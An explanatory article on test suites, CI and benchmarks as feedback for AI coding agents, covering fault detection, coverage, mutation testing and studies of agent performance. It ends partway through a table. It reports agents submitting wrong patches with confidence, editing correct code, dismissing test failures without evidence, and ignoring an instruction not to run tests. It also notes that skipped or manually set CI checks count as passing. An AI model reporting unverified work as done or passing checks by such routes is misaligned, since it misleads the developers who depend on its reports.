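# Test suites and continuous integration as feedback for AI coding agents

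## How do tests and continuous integration give a coding agent feedback?

A coding agent is a large language model that works on software by using tools in a loop. The model issues an action, such as opening a file, changing a line or running a command. The surrounding program carries out the action and returns the result to the model as text, and the model picks its next action, until it judges the task complete. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) defines agents in roughly these terms and contrasts them with older completion assistants, which help a developer write single lines or blocks. Widely used agents include Claude Code, Codex, Copilot, Cursor and Devin. According to a count cited in the paper, 22% to 29% of about 128,000 active repositories (shared stores of a project's files and their history) on the hosting site GitHub showed traces of agent use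 in February 2026.

The output of automated tests is some of the most useful text that the model gets back. An automated test is code that runs other code and checks the result, and a project's collection of tests is its test suite. Developers were building test suites for their own use long before agents existed.

### Faults, failures and tests

Suppose a shop must charge 20% tax on each sale, rounded to the nearest cent. This Python function does the job, almost:

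```python
def tax_cents(net_cents):
    return net_cents * 20 // 100
```

The `//` operator divides and drops the remainder. For a price of 200 cents, the function correctly returns 40. For 199 cents, the tax is 39.8 cents, which should round to 40, but the function returns 39.

The dropped remainder is a fault (also called a "defect" or "bug"), meaning a mistake in the code. A failure is observable wrong behaviour, such as a crash, a wrong output or a failing test. Some faults cause a failure whenever the code runs, others only in specific circumstances, and some never, according to ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), the introductory text of an international certification body for software testers.

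A latent fault has not yet produced any behaviour that someone or something has noticed. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) uses "dormant" more narrowly, for a fault that has not yet put the system into a wrong state. The fault in the tax function stops being dormant with the first sale at 199 cents, but it stays latent until someone or something checks the 39.

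A test makes that comparison:

```python
def test_tax_rounds_to_nearest_cent():
    assert tax_cents(199) == 40
```

The test supplies an input, runs the function and compares the answer with 40. This comparison is the test oracle, the part of a test that determines whether the observed behaviour is right. It is usually an assertion, a statement that makes the test fail if it is false. Someone worked out the number 40 from the tax rule rather than taking it from the program.

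Tests differ in how much of the program they run. A unit test, like the one above, runs a single function or class. An integration test runs several parts together, such as the tax function and the database that stores the invoices. An end-to-end test operates the whole program as a customer would, from filling the basket to reading the total on the receipt. A test of any size can be a regression test, which checks that behaviour that worked before a change still works after it. Once the shop's rounding is correct, the test above serves as a regression test for every later change to the tax code. ISTQB distinguishes regression testing from confirmation testing, which checks whether a fix has removed the failure that prompted it. An agent often does both kinds of testing with one command.

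### The agent's loop

Say a developer has written the test and asks an agent for the function. The agent reads the request, searches the repository for related files and opens them. It writes the two-line function with the `//` sign, then runs a command such as `pytest tests/test_tax.py`, which starts a common Python test runner. The runner prints, among other things:

```
>       assert tax_cents(199) == 40
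E       assert 39 == 40
E        +  where 39 = tax_cents(199)
```

These lines enter the model's context window, the text it can use when choosing its next action. They contain the input, the wrong answer and the expected one, and the runner adds the file and line number, which is enough to identify the rounding as the problem. The agent changes the second line to `return (net_cents * 20 + 50) // 100`, which rounds to the nearest cent, runs the test again, sees it pass and submits the change. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the same cycle for the request "fix the failing tests": run the suite, read the error output, search for the relevant files, read them, edit, and run the tests again.

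Real runs are less tidy. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) labels agents' steps with separate symbols for a clean edit, an edit that causes a syntax error and an edit that causes an import error. It also distinguishes test runs that pass from those that end in a test failure or a runtime error. The distinction matters because a test that never reached its assertion gives no information about the rounding rule. Another symbol stands for a reproduction script, a short program the agent uses to try to make the reported failure happen. This is useful when the suite has no test for the problem.

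A test run can fail for reasons other than a fault in the agent's code, so the agent has to work out the cause before it can use the result. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes agents whose test runs failed repeatedly because they did not know which test runner, folder or settings a repository needed. In one case, all 31 tests passed as soon as the agent used the right command. Truncated or ambiguous output also leads to repeated runs. On a task from the algebra library SymPy, an agent ran a single test eight times within nine steps, filtering the output differently each time, to make sense of two exceptions. It finally set its own changes aside, reran the test on the original code and found that the problem was in the environment. A test can also fail because it checks for the old behaviour that the task asks the agent to remove.

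The agent also decides when to stop. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, an agent handling an ordinary request stops when the model judges that it has finished or needs more context. Agents often run tests before that point, but this isn't guaranteed. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend software feature by feature, recorded the strongest check that an agent ran in each task. The categories, from strongest to weakest, were relevant tests, unrelated tests, a manual trial, only a build, and no check at all. It also recorded whether an agent had dismissed a test failure as unrelated or pre-existing, and whether it had any evidence for that, such as a run of the same test on the untouched code.

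### From pull request to merge

An agent's finished work usually reaches a project as a pull request, a proposed change that developers review before merging it into the shared code. When the pull request is opened, a server tests the change again as part of continuous integration (CI), the practice of committing code to a shared repository often and having a server build and check it automatically each time. According to GitHub's *Continuous integration*, this practice helps developers find errors sooner and leaves them less code to search for the source of each one.

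For the tax function the sequence would look like this:

1. The agent uploads its change and opens the pull request, which triggers a workflow, a list of commands that the project keeps for this purpose.
2. A virtual machine fetches the code and builds it: it installs the packages that the program needs and, in languages that require it, compiles the source.
3. The machine runs the test suite.
4. Linters, programs that inspect source code without running it, check its formatting and style. Many projects add security scans or a measurement of coverage, the share of code lines or branches that the tests execute.
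5. The results appear in the pull request, with logs and sometimes with a note on the exact line concerned.
6. A reviewer reads the change and the results, asks for corrections or approves, and someone merges it.

The order of the steps varies, and steps 3 and 4 often run at the same time. If a check fails, the agent or a developer reads the log and uploads a correction. Each upload starts the CI builds and checks again, as GitHub's *About status checks* explains. The agent can respond to a failure only if it is still running and has access to the results, or if someone restarts it and gives it the log.

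A project can require some of these checks to pass before GitHub allows a merge. However, a passing check does not always mean that the code passed its tests. According to GitHub's *Status checks*, a skipped job reports "Success" and does not block a merge even if the check is required, and anyone with write permission to the repository can set the state of a check. A check can also fail when the code is correct, because some tests are flaky, meaning they sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code.

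CI may run the same tests that the agent ran on its own machine, but it differs in how the tests are chosen, where they run and what happens when they fail. While working, the agent picks which tests to run and may pick one file out of hundreds to save time; in CI, the workflow fixes the selection in advance. If the agent creates a helper file but leaves it out of the pull request, the tests pass locally and the build fails on the server, which has only the uploaded files. The agent can still submit its work after a failed local run, whereas a failed required check in CI blocks the merge. A local run is faster and can give a result within seconds, while the agent still has the relevant code in its context window and before anyone else has to look.

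### A substitute for noticing

In many activities, people can notice their mistakes without tests. A driver who turns the wheel too far sees the car drift and corrects it within a second or two, but software often gives no such signal. If prices are spread evenly over all final digits, the faulty tax function loses one cent on two out of five sales. That adds up to 400 euros on 100,000 sales a year, and the error may go unnoticed until an accountant compares the yearly totals. By then the agent's session is long over, the invoices are out, and other code may depend on the wrong figures.

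The test reveals the fault a minute after the edit, but only because someone decided in advance to try 199 and correctly worked out that the answer should be 40. If the test had used 200 as its input, the faulty function would have passed. It would also have passed if the test had expected 39 for 199, because the test would have treated the wrong answer as correct.

Tests are an imperfect substitute for feedback from real use, because each test checks only the case it was written for and can miss mistakes that nobody foresaw. According to ISTQB, testing can show that faults are present but cannot prove that there are none, and testing everything is feasible only in trivial cases. Suites therefore differ widely in how much they catch. Researchers can estimate this by planting deliberate faults and measuring the share that make a test fail, called the mutation score.

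### Tests as graders

Researchers also use tests to measure how good agents are. Much of this work is modeled on *SWE-bench*, a benchmark that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built from the history of 12 popular open-source Python projects. They started with about 90,000 pull requests and kept those that had been merged, resolved an issue (a bug report or feature request) and changed test files. They then ran each pull request's tests before and after applying the rest of its change, and kept only the cases in which at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

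The agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the human fix. It does not see the tests that came with that fix, so these are held-out tests, which judge a change but give the agent no help in making it. When the agent has submitted its change, a grading program does the following:

1. It restores the original code and installs it.
2. It adds the test files from the human pull request.
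3. It applies the agent's change, with one attempt at repair if the change does not fit.
4. It runs the tests and records which pass.

Each task is graded with two lists of tests. The fail-to-pass tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check whether the agent solved the problem. The pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after the fix, so they are regression tests that check whether the agent broke existing behaviour. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. A task counts as solved only if every test on both lists passes, and a missing test counts as a failure.

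OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives the example of a SymPy function, `kernS`, that crashed when given the formula `(2*x)/(x-1)` as text. The fail-to-pass test gained one line asserting that the function turns this text into the corresponding formula. That expected result follows directly from the issue, and any correct fix will pass.

Tests often match the task description poorly. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task that asks for better use of Python's type hints in a diagram tool. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which does not appear in the description, so a correct solution with another function name fails. The audit covered 138 tasks that one of OpenAI's models had not solved consistently, and reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. The audit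 also found signs that models had seen some of the solutions in training, and OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation too in July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some of its tests reject correct work, and others check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete change can pass. SWE-bench can also accept faulty changes, because its grading tests come only from the test files that the human pull request edited. A change can break something tested only in another file and still count as solved.

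### Three roles of one test

The line `assert tax_cents(199) == 40` can serve three purposes. While the agent works, the test provides feedback. The agent sees the result, can rerun the test as often as it likes, and can usually edit the test file too. When the test is a required check in CI, it must pass before the change can be merged into the shared code. In a benchmark, researchers use the result to grade the finished change, and the agent gets no feedback from it.

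An agent that can see a test can keep adjusting its code until the test passes, so a pass may show little more than that the code handles that case. Passing a held-out test is better evidence that the code works in general, because the agent couldn't fit the code to that particular input. Code that passes both kinds of test can still be wrong. Researchers call a change that passes all available tests a plausible patch, whether or not it is correct.

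## What must happen for a test to expose a fault?

A faulty change can pass every available test because a test fails only if four things happen in sequence. First, the test must run the faulty code, which is often the easiest step.

### Four conditions

Testing researchers call the four conditions reach, infect, propagate and reveal, or RIPR for short:

1. Reach: the test runs the faulty code.
2. Infect: the faulty code puts the program into a wrong internal state, for example by giving a variable the wrong value.
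3. Propagate: the wrong state makes some part of the output wrong.
4. Reveal: the test oracle checks that part of the output and treats it as wrong.

Voas (1992), in *PIE*, named the first three conditions execution, infection and propagation, and described how to estimate the probability of each for a given section of a program. Li and Offutt later added the fourth, according to *Suggestions on Test Suite Improvements with Automatic Infection and Propagation Analysis* (2019). The fourth condition matters because a program's final state can be wrong in only one place. *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (2018) points out that the test passes if its assertion checks only the correct parts.

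A test can miss the fault in the tax function at any of the last three steps. With 200 cents, the faulty line runs, but there is no remainder to drop, so the state stays correct. With 199 cents, the state is wrong, but if the receipt shows tax only in whole euros, 39 and 40 cents both print as 0 and the output is still correct. If the receipt does show cents, the test must still compare the tax with 40, because a test that checks only the date on the receipt will pass.

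### A password that was not a string

Django, a Python framework for building websites, has a command that opens PostgreSQL's command-line program so that a developer can query the site's database by hand. Django issue 10973 was a request to change how the command passes the database password to that program. The command would start the program with Python's `subprocess.run` and supply the password in an environment variable, a named piece of text that one program passes to another. Because these variables hold text, `subprocess.run` does not accept a number as a value.

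Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, used this task to show how a wrong solution gets through. The wrong patches contained code like this:

```python
env = os.environ.copy()
if passwd:
    env['PGPASSWORD'] = passwd
```

The human fix has `str(passwd)` in the last line, which converts the password to text, or a "string" in programmers' terms. The original test, in simplified form, was:

```python
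args, pgpassword = run({'password': 'secret'})
assert pgpassword == 'secret'
```

The helper `run` passes the settings to the new code and returns the password that the code would pass on. The test reaches the fault because the password is not empty, so Python executes the third line. But `'secret'` is already a string, so converting it changes nothing. The right code and the wrong code leave the program in the same state, and no assertion in this test could have distinguished them. Twenty-five patches without the conversion passed, including one from the agent that at the time led the leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 SWE-bench tasks that people had checked.

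A password made of digits and written without quotation marks exposes the fault:

```python
args, pgpassword = run({'password': 12345})
assert pgpassword == '12345'
```

Now the wrong code stores a number where a string belongs, which is the infection. The number then goes to `subprocess.run`, so the wrong state propagates. If the test starts the real database program, Python stops with a type error and the test fails whatever the assertion checks. Many tests of such code instead replace `subprocess.run` with a stand-in that only records what it receives. Then nothing crashes, and the test fails only because the assertion compares the number 12345 with the string `'12345'`, which Python treats as different. An assertion that only checked that a password was present would pass.

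### The odds of finding a fault by chance

A random input may expose a fault even if nobody thinks of an input that would. Suppose a faulty line runs on 10% of all inputs, produces a wrong state on 5% of those, and the wrong state changes the output in 20% of those cases. The share of inputs that trigger a wrong output is then p = 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.001.

One random test misses this fault with probability 1 − p, and n independent random tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one of them exposes the fault is therefore:

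```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

| Share of inputs that trigger the fault (p) | 10 tests | 100 tests | 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (the tax function) | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.0001 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

If each test has a 0.001 probability of exposing a fault, it takes about 3,000 tests to have a 95% chance of exposing it at least once. This calculation assumes that every test has a correct oracle and draws its input afresh from the same range of inputs.

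Real tests are not independent draws. Developers write them to try out a new feature, reproduce a reported failure or raise coverage, as Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) observe in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria*. Automatic test generators do not draw tests independently either. The Java generator Randoop builds longer tests from shorter ones that ran successfully, and EvoSuite, also for Java, searches for tests that increase coverage. Even counting tests is difficult, since one test may contain a single assertion and another dozens.

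This dependence can make a suite much weaker than the formula predicts. A developer who thinks of passwords as text might write 1,000 tests, each with a different string, and all of them would miss the Django fault. The dependence can also make a suite stronger. A tester who deliberately tries zero, an empty value and the limits of each range may find a fault in three attempts that would take thousands of random inputs to find.

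### Coverage and mutation score

Since nobody knows p for faults that nobody has found, developers judge their suites by other measures. The most common is coverage, which comes in several forms:

```
statement coverage = executed statements / all executable statements
branch coverage    = executed branches / all branches
```

A branch is one possible outcome of a decision, such as the true or false side of an `if`. Both measures deal only with the first condition, reach. The original Django test executed the line with the missing conversion, so a coverage report would have marked that line as tested.

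Mutation testing covers all four conditions. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small deliberate change, such as `>` in place of `>=`, and runs the suite on every mutant. The suite detects (or "kills") a mutant if at least one test fails on it.

```
mutation score = detected mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)
```

An equivalent mutant behaves exactly like the original, so no test can detect it. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, give the example of a loop that counts up from 0 in steps of one and stops when `index == 10`. Changing the condition to `index >= 10` does not change its behavior. No program can identify all equivalent mutants, so reported mutation scores are approximate. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) cites estimates that 5% to 20% of generated mutants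 are equivalent.

A small example shows how far the two measures can diverge. A shop charges 500 cents for shipping, and nothing for orders of 5,000 cents or more:

```python
def shipping_cents(total_cents):
    if total_cents >= 5000:
        return 0
    return 500

def test_large_orders_ship_for_less():
    assert shipping_cents(9000) < shipping_cents(1000)
```

The test executes every statement and both branches, so statement and branch coverage are 100%. It detects one of these five mutants, a mutation score of 20%:

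| Change in the mutant | Result for 9,000 | Result for 1,000 | Test | Why the mutant survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `>=` becomes `>` | 0 | 500 | passes | no infection: only an order of exactly 5,000 differs |
| `5000` becomes `4999` | 0 | 500 | passes | no infection: only an order of exactly 4,999 differs |
| `return 0` becomes `return 1` | 1 | 500 | passes | not revealed: 1 is still less than 500 |
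| `return 500` becomes `return 501` | 0 | 501 | passes | not revealed: 0 is still less than 501 |
| `>=` becomes `<` | 500 | 0 | fails | (detected) |

Two assertions, `shipping_cents(5000) == 0` and `shipping_cents(4999) == 500`, would detect all five mutants. Coverage would stay at 100%.

### Do these measures predict fault detection?

Inozemtseva and Holmes tested whether suites with higher coverage are better at detecting faults. They took the developers' suites for five Java programs of roughly 80,000 to 724,000 lines and drew random subsets of 3, 10, 30, 100 tests and so on, with 1,000 subsets of each size and 31,000 in all. They then measured each subset's coverage and the share of mutants it detected.

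Coverage and the number of mutants detected were closely related across subsets of different sizes. Their rank correlation, which is 1 if both measures put the subsets in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated, was between 0.79 and 0.95. But a larger subset tends to have higher coverage and detect more mutants simply because it contains more tests. When subsets of equal size were compared, the correlation was always lower. It fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85 for Apache POI, a library for Microsoft documents, and to about zero for the date library Joda Time. Branch coverage and an even stricter kind predicted mutant detection no better than statement coverage did. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that low coverage can point to poorly tested code, but that high coverage does not indicate an effective suite.

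The experiment used mutants in place of real faults, so its result depends on how well mutants represent real ones. In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), Just, Jalali and colleagues collected 357 faults that developers had found and fixed in five Java programs, and generated 230,000 mutants. For each fault, they compared the developers' suite with and without a test that exposes it, which gave 480 pairs of suites. If mutants resemble real faults, adding that test should raise the mutation score.

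The mutation score rose in 75% of the pairs, whereas statement coverage rose in only 46%. Among the pairs where coverage stayed the same, the mutation score rose in 59%, though usually by only a few mutants. Of the real faults, 73% were coupled to mutants, meaning that a test that exposed the fault also detected at least one additional mutant.

For the other 27%, the exposing tests detected no additional mutant. Better mutation tools could help with some of these faults, but for 63 faults, or 17% of the total, Just and colleagues saw no obvious kind of small code change that would help. In 37 of these the algorithm itself was wrong. Another of the 63 was in a mathematics library, where a line tested `u * v == 0` to check whether either number was zero. In Java the product of two large integers can overflow to 0 even when neither is zero.

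In 2018 Papadakis and colleagues cast doubt on this link too. They drew random suites of fixed size, as Inozemtseva and Holmes had done, and found that mutation scores correlated only weakly with the detection of real faults. Chen and colleagues, who include Holmes, Just and others from the earlier studies, replied that the sampling method itself produces weak correlations. For example, 23 of the 6,068 available tests expose one fault in the Closure compiler. A random tenth of those tests has a 91% chance of including at least one of the 23. Because nearly every suite detects the fault, detection varies little between suites, and even a perfect predictor could reach a correlation of at most 0.56 in this case.

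Chen and colleagues then compared suites of equal size on 231 real faults, adding tests one at a time. Choosing tests that increased coverage and choosing tests that detected more mutants both beat random selection. Coverage worked at least as well as mutants until no test could increase it further. Mutants were still useful after that, and the best results came from using coverage first and mutants afterwards. This fits the four conditions, since a suite has to reach the code before its inputs and assertions can matter. In the SWE-ABS experiments, too, tests aimed at unexecuted lines raised the number of tasks with an exposed wrong patch only from 190 to 198, while adding tests aimed at surviving mutants raised it to 251.

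Evidence from software in use is harder to interpret. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) reports that Kochhar and colleagues studied 100 Java projects and found no significant correlation at the project level between coverage and the number of bugs reported after release. When they divided coverage by the complexity of the code, higher values did go with fewer bugs. The lack of correlation is weak evidence against coverage, because a widely used project may collect more bug reports than an obscure one regardless of its tests.

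For tests written by language models, how well coverage indicates the ability to detect faults depends on whether the code is already correct. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) repeated the older experiments with 101,123 tests that 11 models had written for 318 Java methods, each with a known real fault in its history. The number of tests in a suite hardly mattered. When the models wrote tests for the corrected methods, the models with higher average coverage also tended to detect more mutants. Coverage did not reliably indicate whether tests would expose the fault when the models wrote them for the faulty methods.

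### The oracle problem

Running a program doesn't show what it should do. Someone has to obtain the expected result from another source, such as a specification, a hand calculation or a trusted older version. Researchers call this difficulty the oracle problem.

A test needs no such source to detect a crash, because a program should hardly ever crash, but most faults don't cause one. Just and colleagues also used automatic test generators on the corrected versions of their programs, then ran the resulting tests on the faulty versions. JCrasher, which only looks for unexpected crashes, exposed 2 of 350 faults. EvoSuite, whose tests record how the corrected program behaves and fail if that behaviour changes, exposed 182 of 354. An agent that writes new code has no corrected version whose behaviour it can record.

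The Django example shows that the expected result can be open to dispute. The issue, as Yu and colleagues summarize it, does not mention passwords made of digits. A developer might reasonably want Django to reject a number with a clear error message instead of converting it. The expected value in the assertion `pgpassword == '12345'` comes from the human fix, and running the agent's code could not have supplied it.

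In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) measured how much the oracle matters when models write both the code and the tests. They distinguish triggering a fault from detecting it. A test triggers a fault if the faulty program's output differs from that of a correct reference program. It detects the fault if the output also differs from what the test expects. With a perfect oracle, every test that triggers a fault would also detect it.

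The researchers collected 6,066 faulty programs that five models had written for small Python tasks. From a pool of generated tests, they then assembled suites with the highest coverage or mutation score available. On average, these suites triggered 32% to 39% of the faults, depending on the measure, but detected only about 1% to 2%. The tests often paired an input that triggered the fault with a wrong expected result. When the researchers hid the faulty code and had the model work out the expected results from the task description, detection rose by about 6.6 percentage points on average.

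These figures describe difficult faults. Hamidi and colleagues discarded every fault that a quarter or more of the tests triggered, and kept only the hardest one per task for each model. Most of the models were also small and inexpensive. The detection rates therefore don't carry over to agents in general, but the gap between triggering and detecting shows how much wrong expected results can reduce detection.

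A high mutation score does not rule out such mistakes. If an agent copies the faulty tax function's answer into the test and writes `assert tax_cents(199) == 39`, that test detects a mutant that charges 21% instead of 20%, so it can raise the mutation score. The correct test fails on the faulty code, and mutation testing requires a suite that passes on the original program, so a developer would have to remove the correct test before measuring the score. For this reason, Zhao and colleagues consider mutation scores meaningless for finding faults already in the code.

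## How much does test feedback improve an agent's work?

Without tests, the main sign that an agent has succeeded is that it submits a change. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) measured how reliable this sign is. Four models made five separate attempts at each of 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks, ten from each of five Python projects. Mehta compared how often each model submitted a patch with how often the patch passed the benchmark's held-out tests.

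| Model | Runs with a submitted patch | Runs that solved the task | Tasks with five submissions and no solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 7 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 of 50 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 of 50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 of 50 |

GPT-5 submitted a patch in all 250 runs and solved the task in 44% of them. On 19 tasks, all five of its patches failed. No run crashed or produced an empty patch, so checking only whether the runs finished would have missed these failures. The held-out tests revealed the errors, but only the researcher saw the results. The agents could run commands in the project's environment, so the errors remained after whatever checks they chose to make.

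Repeating a run would not have raised suspicion either, because the five wrong patches for a task tended to be similar. One issue concerned Astropy, a Python library for astronomers, which silently converted certain arrays to another type when a program added them to a table. The correct fix is a four-line change that removes the conversion. In all five runs, Claude kept the conversion and added a warning about a future change. GPT-5 misread the issue the same way in all five of its runs.

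Mehta also gave the models the original bug reports for ten tasks in which the human fix was already in place. The right response was to change nothing, but every model edited the correct code in 60% to 90% of its runs.

### Fixing a known bug and finding an unknown one

Agents do much better when someone tells them what is wrong. *SWEeper-Bench* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 tasks built from 200 open-source web applications, each in the version just before its developers fixed a user-visible bug. The agent receives the code, the running application, a browser and a one-sentence request to find and repair bugs in one product area, such as board sharing in Focalboard, a project management tool. When the agent stops, a second agent opens the repaired application in a browser, repeats the steps that used to trigger the bug and checks that nearby features still work. The agent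 passes the task only if both checks succeed.

The best of 15 agents, Grok 4.6 running in the coding tool Cursor, passed 59.0% of the tasks. Qwen 3.8 Flash passed 57.5%, and Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra each passed 56.5%. Nine of the 15 passed fewer than half. Yao and colleagues then gave five of the agents a detailed description of the bug and the expected behaviour:

| Model | Passed with only the product area | Passed with a bug description |
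|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 35.0% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 42.0% | 96.0% |
| GLM 5.3 | 43.5% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.0% | 96.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 51.5% | 96.5% |

Like a good failing test, a bug description gives a case that goes wrong and the result that should have appeared. The size of the gap is partly due to the choice of bugs, since Yao and colleagues deliberately picked ones that are hard to find but obvious once seen.

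In most unsuccessful runs, the agent never identified the wrong behaviour. On average, agents reached the feature with the bug in 75.4% of runs but identified the wrong behaviour in only 50.0%. They produced a repair that passed both checks in 40.8% of runs, which is about four in five of the runs that identified the wrong behaviour.

Some agents saw the failure but did not recognize it as a bug. In Focalboard, a board that one user shares with another never appears in the second user's sidebar. Seeing this takes nine steps and two accounts, and the fix is a single function call. Claude Fable 5.1 and GLM 5.3 noticed the empty sidebar and repaired it. Claude Opus 5 also saw it but decided it was intended, because the project's existing unit tests expected no sidebar update. GPT-6 Astra moved on without comment.

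The agents also rarely looked for failures in the browser unless told to. Without that instruction, GPT-5.6 Luna opened the browser in 2 of the 200 tasks and GLM 5.3 in 6. When instructed to, both used the browser in every task, and the pass rate rose by 2.5 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 12 points for GLM 5.3.

### A compiler built against test suites

A strong test suite can report bugs in a large project with hardly any human involvement. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in Rust. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 agent sessions, cost just under $20,000, and produced about 100,000 lines of code.

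Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the environment around the agents. He collected existing compiler test suites, wrote scripts that build open-source programs, and added tests when he saw the agents repeat a mistake. While many separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. The test program printed only a few lines and wrote the details to a log. It put the word ERROR and the reason on the same line so that an agent could find errors by searching the log. A fast mode ran a random 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent kept the same sample so that it could spot regressions, but the samples differed between agents so that together they covered all the tests.

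Near the end of the project, new features frequently broke old ones, so Carlini added a CI pipeline and stricter rules meant to prevent this.

Compiling the Linux kernel is one huge task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini therefore used GCC, an established compiler, as a trusted reference. A script compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with the new compiler and the rest with GCC. If the resulting kernel worked, the problem was not in the selected files; if it failed, the script could narrow down the cause by recompiling some of those files with GCC. Each agent could then work on a different bug in different files.

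The finished compiler passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including GCC's "torture" tests, and can build Linux for three types of processor. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Willison (2026) reports that Chris Lattner, known for the compiler projects LLVM and Clang, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

The compiler still had many limitations despite the tests. Even with all its optimizations on, it produced slower programs than GCC does with all optimizations off. It could not build every project, and its assembler and linker, which handle the last steps of producing a program, were still somewhat buggy. It called GCC for one phase of starting Linux on x86 processors because its own output for that phase was over 60 kilobytes, and Linux allows only 32. When Carlini tried to remove these limitations, new features and fixes kept breaking existing functionality.

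In an earlier attempt with the previous model, Opus 4.5, the agents produced a compiler that could pass large test suites but could not compile any large real project.

Carlini did not run the same project without tests, so his account doesn't show how much the tests contributed. C compilers are also unusually easy to test because large test suites already exist and GCC can supply the right answer for almost any input, while a typical business application has neither advantage.

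### How much does running tests add?

For ordinary bug fixes, the most direct measurement comes from taking away the agent's ability to run code. *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2 on 200 SWE-bench tasks. In one condition, the agents could run anything. In another, they were told not to run tests, and the packages the projects needed were missing.

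Across both agents, 279 of 400 attempts succeeded with execution and 274 of 400 without it, a difference of 1.25 percentage points. Without execution, Claude Code used 56% to 62% fewer tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and took about half as long. Claude Code did not always follow the instruction to work without execution, so Lin and colleagues repeated 100 tasks with the test commands blocked. Claude Code solved 63 of them, compared with 67 when it could run tests freely.

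The experiment is too small to rule out a benefit of a few points. Models may also have seen some SWE-bench fixes in training, which would make running the code less necessary. Lin and colleagues found that at most 24% of an agent's patches were identical in the two conditions, and took this as evidence that the agents were not simply reciting memorized fixes.

The agents' own tests explain much of the result. When an agent failed a task despite running tests after editing, those tests had passed at least once in 81% of cases for Claude Code and in all cases for Codex. This feedback wrongly indicated that the patches worked. Agents also waste good feedback. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* describes cases in which agents already had clear test results but reran the same tests without changing the patch.

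### Telling agents to write tests first

In test-driven development, a programmer writes a failing test before the code that should make it pass. Asking agents to work this way has had mixed results.

Mehta told GPT-5 to write and run a minimal failing test before its first edit. The share of runs that solved the task went from 44.4% to 44.0%. It rose 4 points on Astropy and 6 each on Django and the plotting library Matplotlib, but fell 8 on SymPy and 10 on the machine-learning library scikit-learn. Each project had 50 runs, so a change of 6 points is three runs and could easily be chance. Mehta attributes the losses to the extra work on hard tasks. The average run did grow from 10.5 to 17.2 steps, but the limit was 250. The number of tasks with five submissions and no solution fell from 19 to 16.

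*TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) reports a second trial, which measured regressions. A small open model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. With ordinary instructions, its patches broke 6.08% of the tests that had passed before. Instructions to work test-first raised this to 9.94%. When the agent also received a file listing which tests belonged to which source files, the rate fell to 1.82%. The share of tasks solved barely changed, at 31%, 31% and 29% respectively.

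These percentages depend heavily on a few tasks. Under the test-first instructions, 603 of the 799 broken tests came from three Django tasks in which the patch broke every existing test. With the file, the agent submitted no patch for those three tasks. With ordinary instructions, 30% of patches broke at least one test, compared with 33% in each of the other two conditions. The trial therefore supports the claim that a list of relevant tests can prevent large breakages more strongly than the claim that test-first instructions cause them.

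Writing tests first may still help if the agent can revise them. *TDD-Agent* (2026) reports a limited gain when the model wrote tests and then code in a single round, and the best results when it could correct both after seeing the test output. A survey, *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026), concludes that the evidence does not show that writing tests first is generally better than writing them afterward.

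### When feedback helps

Whether feedback helps depends less on when the agent writes a test than on whether the test is right. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ExecCritic*, separated the two jobs. One agent reads the issue and the original code and writes a test, which a program accepts only if it fails on that code. Another agent writes a patch and can revise it up to five times in response to the test, but cannot change the test. By varying who wrote the test, Tao and colleagues could measure the effect of its quality on SWE-bench Verified:

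| Source of the test | Solved by GPT-5.6 | Solved by Qwen3.5-35B |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 81.5% | 61.2% |
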